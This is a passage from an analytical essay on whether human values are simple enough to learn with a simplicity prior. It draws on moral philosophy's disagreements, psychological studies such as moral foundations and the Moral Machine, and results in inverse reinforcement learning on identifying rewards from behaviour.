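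Paul Gowder thinks self-interest, ideology and upbringing distort people's moral judgement in different directions, which could explain why they disagree even if they share the same values. A student may be drawn to rule utilitarianism because it suits commitments she already has, then spend a career finding better arguments for it. Such distortions would also keep philosophers disagreeing even if the moral truth had a short description.

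Leiter can extend his explanation to other parts of philosophy. Nietzsche thought that philosophers build their theories of reality and knowledge to serve their moral aims, so differing psychological needs would divide them there too. This may be plausible for free will or God. It's less plausible for proper names, where 34% of philosophers in the 2009 survey thought a name means only the thing it refers to and 29% thought it has a further sense.

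The parties may also disagree about what a moral theory is supposed to do. Some philosophers want a test that separates right acts from wrong ones, and others want an account of the character a person should develop. Each question could have a short answer, and the dispute would then shrink once people stopped treating the answers as rivals. Julian Young, also replying to Leiter, thinks the mistake is to want principles without exceptions, an ambition that Kant took from Newton's physics. Young thinks moral truths hold only "for the most part". He gives the example of a captain who has a sick man thrown out of a lifeboat so that the other nineteen can row to safety, and he thinks such a case has no right answer.

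Young's explanation most resembles complexity. If "Keep your promises" has exceptions that no rule shorter than a list of them can generate, people who look for an exceptionless principle will fail in different ways. But a rule that usually holds can be very short, so a learner that could tolerate some mistakes might need only such rules.

### What philosophers agree does not work

Supporters of the argument from history often conflate the fact that philosophers disagree about which theory is correct with the observation that each simple theory gives the wrong answer in some case where nearly everyone agrees.

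Theories can disagree with each other without failing to fit people's judgements, and the reverse is also possible. Everyone in Helton's first community accepts hedonism, so there is no disagreement between theories. But if they were all still horrified by a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to save five others, hedonism would fit their judgements just as badly. Philosophers could also keep arguing about short theories that all fit perfectly.

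Values are complex, in the sense used here, if no short theory fits people's judgements. Each short theory that fails on cases where people agree is a direct instance of this, and so is stronger evidence of complexity than disagreement among philosophers, which is at best an indirect sign.

Philosophers have also largely converged on the evidence. For the same article, Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly all of them regard as successful. One suggestion was that simple versions of utilitarianism are wrong because they would allow doctors to take a person's organs by force. Like this one, most of the suggested arguments were against a fairly specific view. So philosophers seem to make progress in ruling out simple theories, even while they disagree about what should replace them.

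Bayes' rule gives a different result for this evidence. If values are complex, every short theory that philosophers try will fail, so the first probability is 1. If values are simple, every theory so far will have failed only if philosophers have not yet tried the right one. Call the chance that they would have tried it by now t. From even odds, the probability of complexity is

1 / (1 + (1 − t)).

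With t = 0.5 this is 67%, and with t = 0.9 it is 91%. Most of the rival explanations are unconvincing here. Professional rewards for disagreement or the lack of a way to choose between theories could keep philosophers disagreeing indefinitely, but they wouldn't make a theory that fits everyone's judgements appear not to fit. The youth of secular ethics still matters, because a young field may have tried few theories.

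It's hard to say how large t is. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter. On that estimate, there are about 2^41, or two trillion, plausible sentences as long as "Always do what produces the most pleasure". Philosophers have examined perhaps a few hundred of them, though hardly any of the two trillion are moral theories and philosophers don't search at random. The right theory might also use a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

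The failures of simple theories and the disagreement among philosophers shouldn't both count at full strength, because philosophers disagree partly because every simple theory has known counterexamples. If the failures alone give odds of 2 to 1 for complexity and the disagreement alone gives 1.5 to 1, multiplying them gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Multiplying is right only if knowing about the failures doesn't make the disagreement more likely. If the failures fully explain the disagreement, the odds stay at 2 to 1.

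Claims that everyone agrees about a case also need checking. Young lists "Gods should be worshipped" among the moral statements that nobody could deny without misunderstanding the words, but an atheist can understand it and still deny it. The lifeboat case can't count against a simple theory, since people are torn about it.

A defender of a simple theory can reply that the judgements are mistaken. Alastair Norcross, in the discussion under Leiter's post, grants that no plausible or manageable theory yields the judgements most people favour. He says philosophers who trust those judgements either produce a "ptolemaic monstrosity" like Frances Kamm's *Intricate Ethics* or give up on principles. He prefers to distrust the judgements because families and religious traditions shape them, and he mentions Christian ideas about sex that date back to Augustine. He thinks this influence persists even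 in people who gave up religion long ago, so by his standard secular ethics has not yet begun.

This may work as a defence of a simple moral truth if the defender can explain why nearly everyone is wrong about the surgeon without undermining the judgements that support her own theory. But if she uses it as a claim about what people value, she concedes most of what the complexity thesis needs. If Augustine still influences what people approve of, an accurate account of their present values has to include his influence.

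### Planets, grammar and photographs

Other fields have had long searches for rules too, and some have ended. In the second century, Ptolemy described the motion of the planets with circles that moved on other circles. In 1600, astronomers were still divided between his system, that of Copernicus and that of Tycho Brahe. Someone who applied the argument from history that year would have concluded that planetary motion probably had no short description. Nine years later, Johannes Kepler published the first two of his three laws, which say that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

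A long dispute can have a short answer, as the one over planetary orbits did, so the probability of lasting disagreement about something simple can't be close to zero. But one example isn't enough to estimate that probability, especially one that people remember because it ended so well. The way it ended is also discouraging for ethics. Kepler gave up a model built from circles because it missed Tycho's observations of Mars by up to 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon, and he trusted the observations. Moral philosophers have no measurements that the losing side would have to accept.

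The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Astronomers who used only uniform circular motion could approximate Kepler's ellipses by adding circles, but they would have needed infinitely many for an exact description. Kepler's description was shorter because it used a different vocabulary. Moral theories may likewise look long because philosophers lack the right concepts.

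Grammar is closer to ethics in that people can agree about cases while experts disagree about the theory. English speakers agree at once that "The dog the chased cat" is wrong, but linguists still argue about why. Pāṇini's grammar of Sanskrit, which is more than two thousand years old, has nearly 4,000 very short rules. For decades programmers tried to write rules by hand for analysing and translating English, but programs that learn from large collections of text now work better.

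People also agree about which photographs contain a cat, but programmers never managed to write a rule that reliably picks them out. In 2012 a neural network with about 60 million parameters won ImageNet, the main object-recognition competition, with an error rate of about 15%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of about 26%.

In both fields, short rules kept failing on cases that people judge alike, as simple moral theories do. These comparisons therefore support the second kind of evidence. They suggest that people can make quick, confident and widely shared judgements without any rule short enough for a person to write down. Grammar and cats may still have shorter descriptions than the networks that learned them. Sixty million parameters are only an upper limit on the description's length, and the program that trained them was far shorter, though it needed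 more than a million labelled pictures. Noam Chomsky has argued that human languages share an innate core, which is very small in his later work, and that they differ mostly outside it. Human values might likewise have a small common core and a very large number of learned details.

Which comparison is better depends on what someone is trying to describe. If moral truths exist independently of human minds, the planets are at least as good a guide to them as grammar is. But for a learner that has to predict human judgements about right and wrong, grammar and object recognition are closer comparisons, because those judgements come from human brains, as judgements about sentences and cats do.

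## What psychology and prediction studies find about the structure of human values

Psychologists have also looked for a short list of basic values, and they have more data than philosophers do. Some group questionnaire answers or anthropologists' reports into a few categories. Others build models that predict people's choices and compare short models with long ones. A value learner also has to predict people's choices, so these results are more relevant to its prior than disputes between ethical theories are.

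### Schwartz's circle of values

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people in all cultures recognise ten basic values. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* lists them as conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence. Researchers measure them by asking people how important various goals are as guiding principles in their lives.

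Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values go together, so people who rate security highly tend to rate conformity highly too. Values on opposite sides conflict, so the same people tend to care less about self-direction. In an idealised version with ten evenly spaced values, two numbers and a person's average rating would be enough to work out all ten ratings:

rating of a value = average rating + s × cos(d)

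Here d is the angle between that value and the one the person cares about most, and s is how strongly the person favours the latter. Suppose Ana cares most about security and s is 2, so she rates security 2 points above her average. Conformity is one place away on the circle, or 36 degrees, so she rates it about 1.6 points above average. Self-direction is on the opposite side, so she rates it 2 points below average.

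Real ratings follow this pattern only roughly. Researchers usually test the theory by mapping the values according to how strongly their ratings correlate, then checking whether they appear in the predicted order. That test doesn't produce a percentage of variance explained. Schwartz's 1992 samples were students in 20 countries, according to *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019). *Basic human values and safety in geriatric organizations* says researchers have since validated the theory in more than 80 cultures. However, *Values, intercultural sensitivity, and uncertainty management* says comparing values across cultures remains hard.

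Basic values are hard to count mainly because Schwartz's circle of values has no natural divisions. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that researchers can divide it into as many values as suit their study. Schwartz later divided it into 19. A list of ten basic values and a list of 19 may describe the same data, so the number of entries on such a list is a poor measure of how complex human values are.

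### Moral foundations

In 2004 Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed that cultures build their moralities on five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers disagreed about whether the questionnaire used to measure them worked outside the West. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* found support for the five foundations in 30 societies, although the questions measured the foundations differently in Western and non-Western cultures. Another team gave the same short questionnaire to people in 27 countries and concluded that the scores were not meaningfully comparable between countries.

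Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, revised both the theory and the questionnaire. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They split fairness into equality (everyone should get the same) and proportionality (people should get what they have earned). They wrote 116 statements, tried them out in five countries, and kept 36, six for each foundation. Participants rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. One statement about care is "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue."

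Atari and colleagues' main test involved 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 200 in each. Scores for equality and proportionality had an average correlation of 0.21, which supports treating them as separate foundations, though it ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. When the researchers pooled all the answers, the six foundations fitted them very well, scoring 0.98 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. When they tested the same structure across countries, the score was 0.896, just below the 0.90 that many psychologists treat as a minimum.

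Atari and colleagues then gave the new questionnaire to 1,410 people, mostly Americans, along with other psychological tests. On average, the six foundation scores explained 37% of the variance in 30 other measures, such as empathy, religiosity and political orientation, compared with 30% for the old questionnaire. Most of the variance was left unexplained, and even the 37% may overstate how much the theory explains, because some of the other tests contain similar questions. For example, the religiosity test includes questions about devotion, and the statements about purity include one about the sacredness of the body.

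The foundations also don't mean quite the same thing in every country. Researchers usually accept a comparison between countries if no more than 25% of certain parameters differ, but for purity the figure was almost 40%. The statement that the body is like a temple was the largest source of these differences. In an American sample, care and equality formed one group and the other four foundations formed another, but in 16 of the 19 countries all six belonged to a single group. Japan had the lowest average score on five of the six foundations. Japanese people may care less about those five, or they may just avoid the top of a five-point scale.

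According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), the researchers also cite as a limitation that all the participants had enough education to complete an online survey.

### Morality as cooperation

Curry and colleagues derive their list from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice depends on what others choose. For instance, two people who want the same land can avoid a fight by respecting the claim of whoever had it first. Curry and colleagues use game theorists' solutions to several such problems to predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property.

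To test this, they searched anthropologists' reports on 60 societies and read 3,460 paragraphs. They found 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who may admire open theft because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of the owner.

This evidence is weaker than the figure of 961 out of 962 makes it look. The mere mention of "family loyalty" in a report counted as approval. Two of the three people who classified the paragraphs had co-written the study. Before the three discussed their differences, the third, who didn't know the hypothesis, agreed with the other two moderately well overall but poorly on the division of disputed resources. The three found approval of fair division in only nine societies, compared with 54 for property. Curry and colleagues think that more detailed reports would have filled many of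 these gaps.

The study recorded only whether approval was present, so it can't provide a figure for variance explained either. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies rank the seven values differently, with some putting family before group and others the reverse, but they couldn't measure this. A learner would need those rankings whenever two of the values conflict.

The theory also has a short version, in which the underlying test is always "Does this behavior promote cooperation?" This question has 39 characters, two fewer than the hedonist's principle. Curry and colleagues hold that people will condemn cooperation only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves work together to rob a bank. But applying the test would require someone to decide which cooperation is larger, and this makes exceptions easy to explain away. For example, Curry and colleagues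 say that in the case of the Chuuk thief, respect for daring outweighed respect for property.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study, wondered what could refute such a theory. He also thought it covered too little, since people everywhere have moral views about sex, the treatment of the dead and hitting strangers in the face. People who are outraged by a man having sex with a pig are not outraged because they think he is a bad cooperator.

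### What a few dimensions leave out

Psychologists' dimensions summarise how people's values differ. They rely on what people share and on what the words in the questions mean, but don't describe either, so a short list of dimensions doesn't mean that human values have a short description. Similarly, a tailor can fit most men with a handful of measurements because bodies are so similar in other ways.

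Scores on the 2023 moral foundations questionnaire describe a person very compactly, but they leave out the information needed to interpret them. Each of the six foundation scores is the sum of six answers from 1 to 5, so it has 25 possible values. Together the scores take 6 × log₂ 25, or about 28 bits, whereas the 36 separate answers could take up to 36 × log₂ 5, or about 84 bits. Interpreting the scores also requires the 36 statements, which run to about 2,600 characters, or 21,000 bits at eight bits a character. To understand those statements, a program would need to know what concepts such as suffering and chastity mean.

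The scores also wouldn't help the shopping assistant choose Ana's eggs. Five of the six statements about care mention people or human beings, and none mentions animals, so Ana could get the highest possible score for care and still be indifferent to hens.

Like PhilPapers, Atari and colleagues found little use in questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, and they considered dropping any statement that most people answered at one end of the scale. A statement such as "It is wrong to let a child drown to keep your clothes dry" would be among the first considered for removal, although a learner that got it wrong would be dangerous.

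The dimensions could still help a learner that already had a long description of what people in general value. The learner might need only a few dozen more bits to adapt that description to Ana. A steep simplicity prior could therefore be reasonable for learning how people's values differ, even if it is bad for learning the values they share.

### Short and long models in the Moral Machine

Studies that predict judgements avoid one of these problems, because a model that leaves out something important should predict less accurately. The largest set of such judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should kill. The car can stay on course or swerve, and a different group dies in each case. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published results from about 40 million decisions collected on the site from more than 200 countries.

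*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists nine preferences about how a car should choose whom to spare, from strongest to weakest. People preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. They also favoured people of high status, people of healthy weight, females and pedestrians, and they slightly preferred the car to stay on course. People all over the world had these preferences, but their weights differed between Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries.

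Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used 15.2 million of the decisions to compare short models with a neural network. They trained each model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. The short models give each side a value, v, and turn the difference into a probability:

P(people save the left side) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

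If the left side is worth 1 more than the right, people save it 73% of the time. One model adds up a weight for each character. There are 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. Another model has only two principles, one against swerving and one against saving people who are crossing illegally. A third combines the first two models and has 22 weights. The neural network has roughly 3,500 parameters and can learn that a feature matters only in combination with others.

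| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Weights for characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and principles (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| The same, with principles added after comparison with the network | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model with 22 weights achieves about 84% of the possible improvement over guessing, and the network achieves 88%. The smaller model works surprisingly well. It works better with both kinds of consideration than with either alone, which fits the philosophers' answers about the two trolley cases.

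The bottom row of the table is a ceiling set by both disagreement among people and their inconsistency. If a dilemma splits people 70 to 30, a model that sees only the dilemma can predict at most 70% of the answers, even if each person would always answer it the same way. The ceiling is somewhat too high because Agrawal and colleagues calculated it from the same answers it was supposed to predict. For example, if five people answer a dilemma by tossing coins, the majority answer will match 69% of their answers on average, even though the answers are random.

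A learner that serves only Ana can avoid the problem of disagreement between people by learning about her, but her own inconsistency still limits how accurately it can predict her answers. If she slips at random on 10% of two-option questions, she will contradict herself on 18% of the questions she answers twice (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and no model can predict more than 90% of her answers.

Whether the network's lead of 1.2 points over the 22 weights justifies its length depends on the amount of data. The network scores better on Akaike's criterion, which penalises extra parameters, even though it has about 160 times as many, because the penalty hardly matters with millions of decisions. The scores imply that the network's better predictions shorten the description of the data by about 0.04 bits per decision. At 32 bits each, its extra parameters take up about 112,000 bits, so the network gives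 a shorter total description only after about three million decisions. Over forty choices like Ana's, its better predictions would save about 1.5 bits.

To find out what the short model had missed, Agrawal and colleagues then looked for the dilemmas on which it disagreed most with the network and tried to name what those dilemmas had in common. For example, the short model often predicted that people would save an animal crossing legally over a human crossing illegally, because its penalties for swerving and for breaking the law together outweighed the human's greater value. Most people saved the human, so the researchers added a principle that humans come before animals. After four rounds, the revised model was as accurate as the network, and each of its principles had a name and a weight.

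Some of the new principles had exceptions of their own. In follow-up experiments with 2,086 participants, people who had to choose between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans. They also seemed to excuse children who crossed illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. Few dilemmas involve such exceptions, so a learner could ignore them and still do well on average, even if it got every case with a criminal or a jaywalking child wrong.

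### Noise that looks like a missing principle

A prediction may also appear wrong because of an error in the data. In one Moral Machine dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to save the animals, so the 99.4% figure is almost certainly a mistake. A researcher who trusted it might overfit by adding a special principle for a dog with three cats.

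Agrawal and colleagues explain why large collections of data are full of such traps. If errors in the data are random, then on average

(data − model)² = (truth − model)² + variance of the errors

Suppose the model is typically wrong by 1 point and the data by 3. The average squared difference between them is then 1 + 9 = 10, and nine-tenths of it comes from errors in the data. The largest differences are even less informative, because the worst error in the data tends to grow with the number of dilemmas. This is why Agrawal and colleagues compared their short model with the network's predictions, which smooth out errors in single dilemmas. The method works only if the network's errors are smaller than those in the data, which takes a great deal of data to achieve.

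Noise also makes a record of behaviour harder to compress. Suppose Ana follows a short rule but slips at random on 10% of her choices. A program that reproduces her choices exactly needs the rule and a list of her slips. The list takes about 0.47 bits per choice, or about 470 bits for 1,000 choices and 470,000 bits for a million. If we measured the complexity of her values by the length of this program, they would seem far more complex after a million choices than after 1,000, even though her rule had stayed the same.

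### What the scenarios leave out

A narrow set of scenarios, by contrast, makes values look simpler than they are. In the pedestrian dilemmas, 42 numbers describe everything about a case. Nobody in them is the participant's daughter, has consented to the risk, or was promised a safe crossing, so the data can't be used to learn how people weigh such things. Similarly, a model of Ana's first forty choices would need only one weight, for price.

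Some of the simplicity comes from the experiment's design. Its designers built the dilemmas around six contrasts, such as humans against animals and old against young. Adding these contrasts to Agrawal and colleagues' model made it more accurate, so part of what the model captured was the structure of the experiment.

The designers also limited what people could choose. *How does the method change what we measure?* notes that studies of driverless cars typically force people to choose between two options. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this did the most good. Participants can't express that preference in a study where the car can only kill one group or the other.

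Researchers can narrow the data further by choosing which features to analyse. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* uses Moral Machine answers to measure how closely people follow different ethical theories. It leaves out the characters' social status, gender and fitness because those theories don't distinguish people on these grounds. The omission is reasonable for comparing theories, but it removes three of the nine preferences that Awad and colleagues found.

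The Moral Machine also spares the model most of the task of recognition by supplying labels such as "criminal" or "pregnant woman" as inputs. A learner that had to recognise these from a camera would need something closer to the 60 million parameters of the ImageNet winner than to 22 weights.

### Who should get the kidney?

Decisions about who should receive a donated kidney are more realistic, and researchers have tried to build people's moral views into the systems that match donors with patients. They usually show participants pairs of patients, ask who should get the kidney, and fit a model that gives each feature of a patient a fixed weight. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out whether people decide this way.

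Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature an uneven weight. For example, a participant might ignore age until a patient is over 70. A model with a fixed weight for age can't match her view, because it treats the difference between patients of 40 and 60 the same as the difference between patients of 60 and 80. A model with a threshold can match it and needs only one more number. So the failure of fixed weights in such cases is only weak evidence that people's values need a long description.

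The participants also simplified their decisions. Some considered only a few features, and others gave each patient points for good features. If people really decide this way, one person's rule may be shorter than a model that assigns a weight to every feature. But participants cared about different features and combined them differently, so a single short rule would fit the group badly.

Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their decisions. Keswani and colleagues point out that standard methods assume stable preferences. These methods would treat a change of mind as noise, even when the person had thought of something new. If the goal is to learn what people would value after reflection, a learner may need to give the later answer much more weight than the earlier one.

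Keswani and colleagues have a good reason to study how people decide as well as what they decide. If two models fit the same answers from a person, the one that works more like the person is more likely to predict their decisions about new patients. But we can't measure any model's accuracy from twenty interviews, and people's explanations may be inaccurate, as when men who were handed a photograph they hadn't chosen explained why they had chosen it.

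### How psychology's record compares with philosophy's

Moral philosophers mostly want principles that would justify a moral judgement, so they can reject some judgements as mistaken. Psychologists want to describe or predict people's judgements, whether or not they are good. When Moral Machine participants favour people of high status, a philosopher may call this a prejudice, but a model of what people choose has to include it.

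Psychologists also have better ways than ethicists to find out that they are wrong. Before collecting data, Atari and colleagues published 18 predictions about how the foundations would relate to other measures, and 17 came true. Agrawal and colleagues tested their models on dilemmas not used to fit them. Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good data to do this. So we know that 22 weights predict 75.6% of choices in a certain kind of dilemma, but nobody has a comparable figure for Kant's principle or Ross's seven duties.

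Better tests haven't led psychologists to agree on what the basic values are. Bloom lists rival views on which morality has one foundation, three, five or perhaps six, and says "nobody yet knows which views, if any, are correct." Lawrence Kohlberg thought morality comes down to justice, and Kurt Gray thinks it comes down to harm. Others propose several basic values but disagree about which ones. Curry and colleagues include bravery and property, which are not among the foundations in moral foundations theory, and they deny that care and purity are separate parts of morality.

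Lists of basic values differ partly because each team mostly tests its own list with its own materials. None of the 36 statements about moral foundations mentions theft, so the answers can't show whether respect for property is a basic value. Curry and colleagues didn't look for purity in their reports, so their results can't rule it out as a basic value. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) compares the revised foundations with an alternative theory, morality as cooperation. More comparisons like that could help, but they may not settle how many values there are, since Schwartz's circle shows that the same data can support lists of different lengths.

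Psychologists' disagreement weakens the argument from history somewhat. They share statistical methods and can collect new data, yet they can't agree on a list. Philosophers have neither advantage, so we should be less surprised that they disagree, even if a short theory fits. But moral foundations theory dates only from 2004, so psychologists have had far less time to reach agreement.

The psychological studies support part of the case for complexity. The best short models combine several considerations, and people make exceptions that those models miss. But the models' weights and principles can be described fairly briefly, and neither psychologists nor philosophers have measured how long a description of the underlying concepts would be.

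## Simplicity priors in learning rewards from behaviour

The short models of Moral Machine answers fit weights to single choices between labelled options. People also make choices whose benefits come only several steps later, such as walking to a distant shop because it sells better bread. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so every method needs a rule for choosing among them, and most of these rules favour rewards that are simple in some sense.

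### From behaviour to a set of rewards

The input is a record of the situations a person was in (states) and what she did in each (actions), together with a model of how actions change the situation. The program then needs an assumption about how her choices depend on reward. This assumption usually concerns the quantity

Q(s, a) = reward now + γ × expected value of the next state, if she acts well from then on

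where s is the state, a the action, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person always takes the action with the highest Q. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed only that she takes better actions more often:

P(a | s) ∝ e^(αQ(s, a))

Here α measures how reliably she picks good actions. The output is the set of reward functions that would lead such a person to behave as she did.

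Suppose Ana is in her kitchen or her garden, and each minute she can stay or move to the other. She always goes to the garden and stays there. Let g be her reward for a minute in the garden and k her reward for a minute in the kitchen. If she always takes the best action, her behaviour shows only that g is at least as high as k. She might like the garden (g = 1, k = 0) or dislike the kitchen (g = 0, k = −1). Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) make the same point in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* about an agent that moves from A to B.

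A constant reward, such as g = k = 0, fits too. If every minute is worth the same wherever Ana spends it, no action is worse than any other, so whatever she does is optimal. The general condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out, makes this easy to check. For a person who takes action a₁ in every state, a list of rewards R fits if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)^(−1) R ≥ 0

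Each P is a table of the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and I is the identity matrix. The second bracket adds up future rewards, so the condition is that switching to a for one step never increases the total future reward. If R is constant, every future has the same total reward, so the left side is zero.

The noisy assumption rules out constant rewards, because under a constant reward Ana would move at random. Say she takes the garden option 90% of the time, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The gap between her two Q values is 0.9 × (g − k), and odds of 9 to 1 require a gap of ln 9, so g − k is about 2.44. Her mistakes therefore show how much she prefers the garden, which we couldn't infer if she always chose it. They don't show whether she likes the garden or dislikes the kitchen.

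Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found a formula for every reward that fits a closely related kind of noisy agent:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, λ sets how random the agent is, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The function v can assign any number to each state, and each choice of v gives a different reward with the same behaviour. For example, a house with ten rooms and four actions in each has 40 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each room add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves ten undetermined however long the program observes the agent.

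### Ambiguity that changes behaviour elsewhere

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all of Ana's rewards doesn't change the best action in any state. (Under the noisy assumption, doubling would make her more consistent, but halving α cancels the effect, so a program that doesn't know α can't learn the scale of her rewards.) In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call ambiguity unproblematic when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use. They show that most kinds of data are enough to find the best behaviour in the environment the data came from.

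Adding the same constant to g and k makes no difference while Ana can only move between the two rooms. It can matter in other environments, such as one where she can also leave the house for good and receive a reward of 0 from then on. The rewards g = 2.44, k = 0 and g = −1, k = −3.44 fit her earlier behaviour equally well, but she should stay in the garden under the first and leave at once under the second.

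When outcomes depend on chance, a learner may be able to infer even less about the reward from behaviour. Suppose Ana buys sealed boxes of fruit, half of which contain apples and half pears, and her choices show that a box is worth 4 units to her. She may value both fruits at 4, or she may value apples at 10 and pears at −2, which also averages 4. If the supplier switches to pears only, a learner that inferred the first reward will keep buying boxes that Ana may not want.

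Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one, then for any value we choose, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value. For example, pears could be worth −100 if apples were worth 108. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's result. A learner could avoid the problem by rewarding the act of buying a box, but it would then value every box at 4 regardless of its contents and confidently buy the pears.

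According to Skalse and colleagues, if the new environment consists mostly of situations that never came up in the old one, the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of reward it favours regardless of the data. A simplicity prior is one such bias.

Observing someone in more than one environment helps identify their reward. If Ana also buys from a second supplier, three-quarters of whose boxes contain pears, and values those boxes at 1, the only values that fit both records are 10 for apples and −2 for pears. Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different values of γ, can identify the whole reward up to a constant. But as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the reward stays ambiguous if a single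 change to it, other than adding a constant, would leave behaviour the same in both environments.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers several people who act in different environments but share one reward function. This is a strong assumption, because people weigh even widely shared values differently. A program that observes only Ana does not need this assumption, but it must wait for her circumstances to change while her values stay the same.

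Later work has mostly made these limits more precise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, for choosing one reward from those that fit the behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a "least-squares" reward for the same purpose. Such conventions give statisticians a definite quantity to estimate, but they don't show that this quantity is what the person wants. All these results also assume that the relationship between reward and choices is known, but the standard assumptions about it are wrong in most applications, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes.

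### Small, sparse and short rewards

Researchers in this field often expect rewards to be simple. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, describe the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend can predict the destination but none of the turns.

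This is a good reason to expect a reward function to be shorter than a full list of what a person does in every situation, but not to expect it to be short. Michaud and colleagues think human objectives are too complicated to describe by hand. They expect the gap in complexity between objectives and behaviour to widen, mainly because more capable systems will behave in more complicated ways.

Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit by solving an optimisation problem. Writing a* for the action the person takes, the program should

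maximise Σ_s [Q(s, a*) − Q(s, next-best action)] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

while keeping every reward below some maximum size. The first sum favours rewards under which the person's actions are clearly better than the alternatives, which excludes constant rewards. The maximum is there because otherwise the program could increase the first sum without limit by multiplying all the rewards. The second sum is the simplicity penalty. It charges λ for each unit of reward, so a reward that adds too little to the first sum drops to zero. Raising λ leaves fewer and fewer states with any reward.

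Ramachandran and Amir start instead from a prior over reward functions and update it by Bayes' rule. They suggest a uniform prior for someone who knows nothing about the rewards. When most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian prior, proportional to e^(−r²/2σ²) for a reward of r in a state, or a Laplacian one, proportional to e^(−|r|/2σ). If only a few states are goals, they use a prior with peaks at the highest and lowest possible rewards. For an adventure game, they designed a prior that links the rewards of similar states, since whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure.

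The logarithm of the Laplacian prior is, apart from a constant, −(1/2σ) Σ|R(s)|, which is Ng and Russell's penalty with λ = 1/2σ. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the person acts optimally and the program knows what she does in every state, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. So a program with such a penalty has a prior, even if its designers don't think of it as one.

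None of these formulas measures description length. The table compares four rewards on a grid of 100 squares. The last column gives the number of bits needed to specify which squares have a reward.

| Reward | Squares with a reward | Sum of sizes (Laplacian) | Sum of squares (Gaussian) | Description of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on one square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 bits |
| 0.1 on ten scattered squares | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 44 bits |
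| 1 on every black square of a chessboard pattern | 50 | 50 | 50 | one short rule |
| 1 on 50 scattered squares | 50 | 50 | 50 | 96 bits |

The Gaussian prior assigns a higher probability to the ten scattered squares than to the single square, although the ten squares take 37 more bits to describe. The Laplacian prior assigns the two equal probability. Both priors assign the chessboard the same probability as the 50 scattered squares, while a description-length prior makes the chessboard far more probable.

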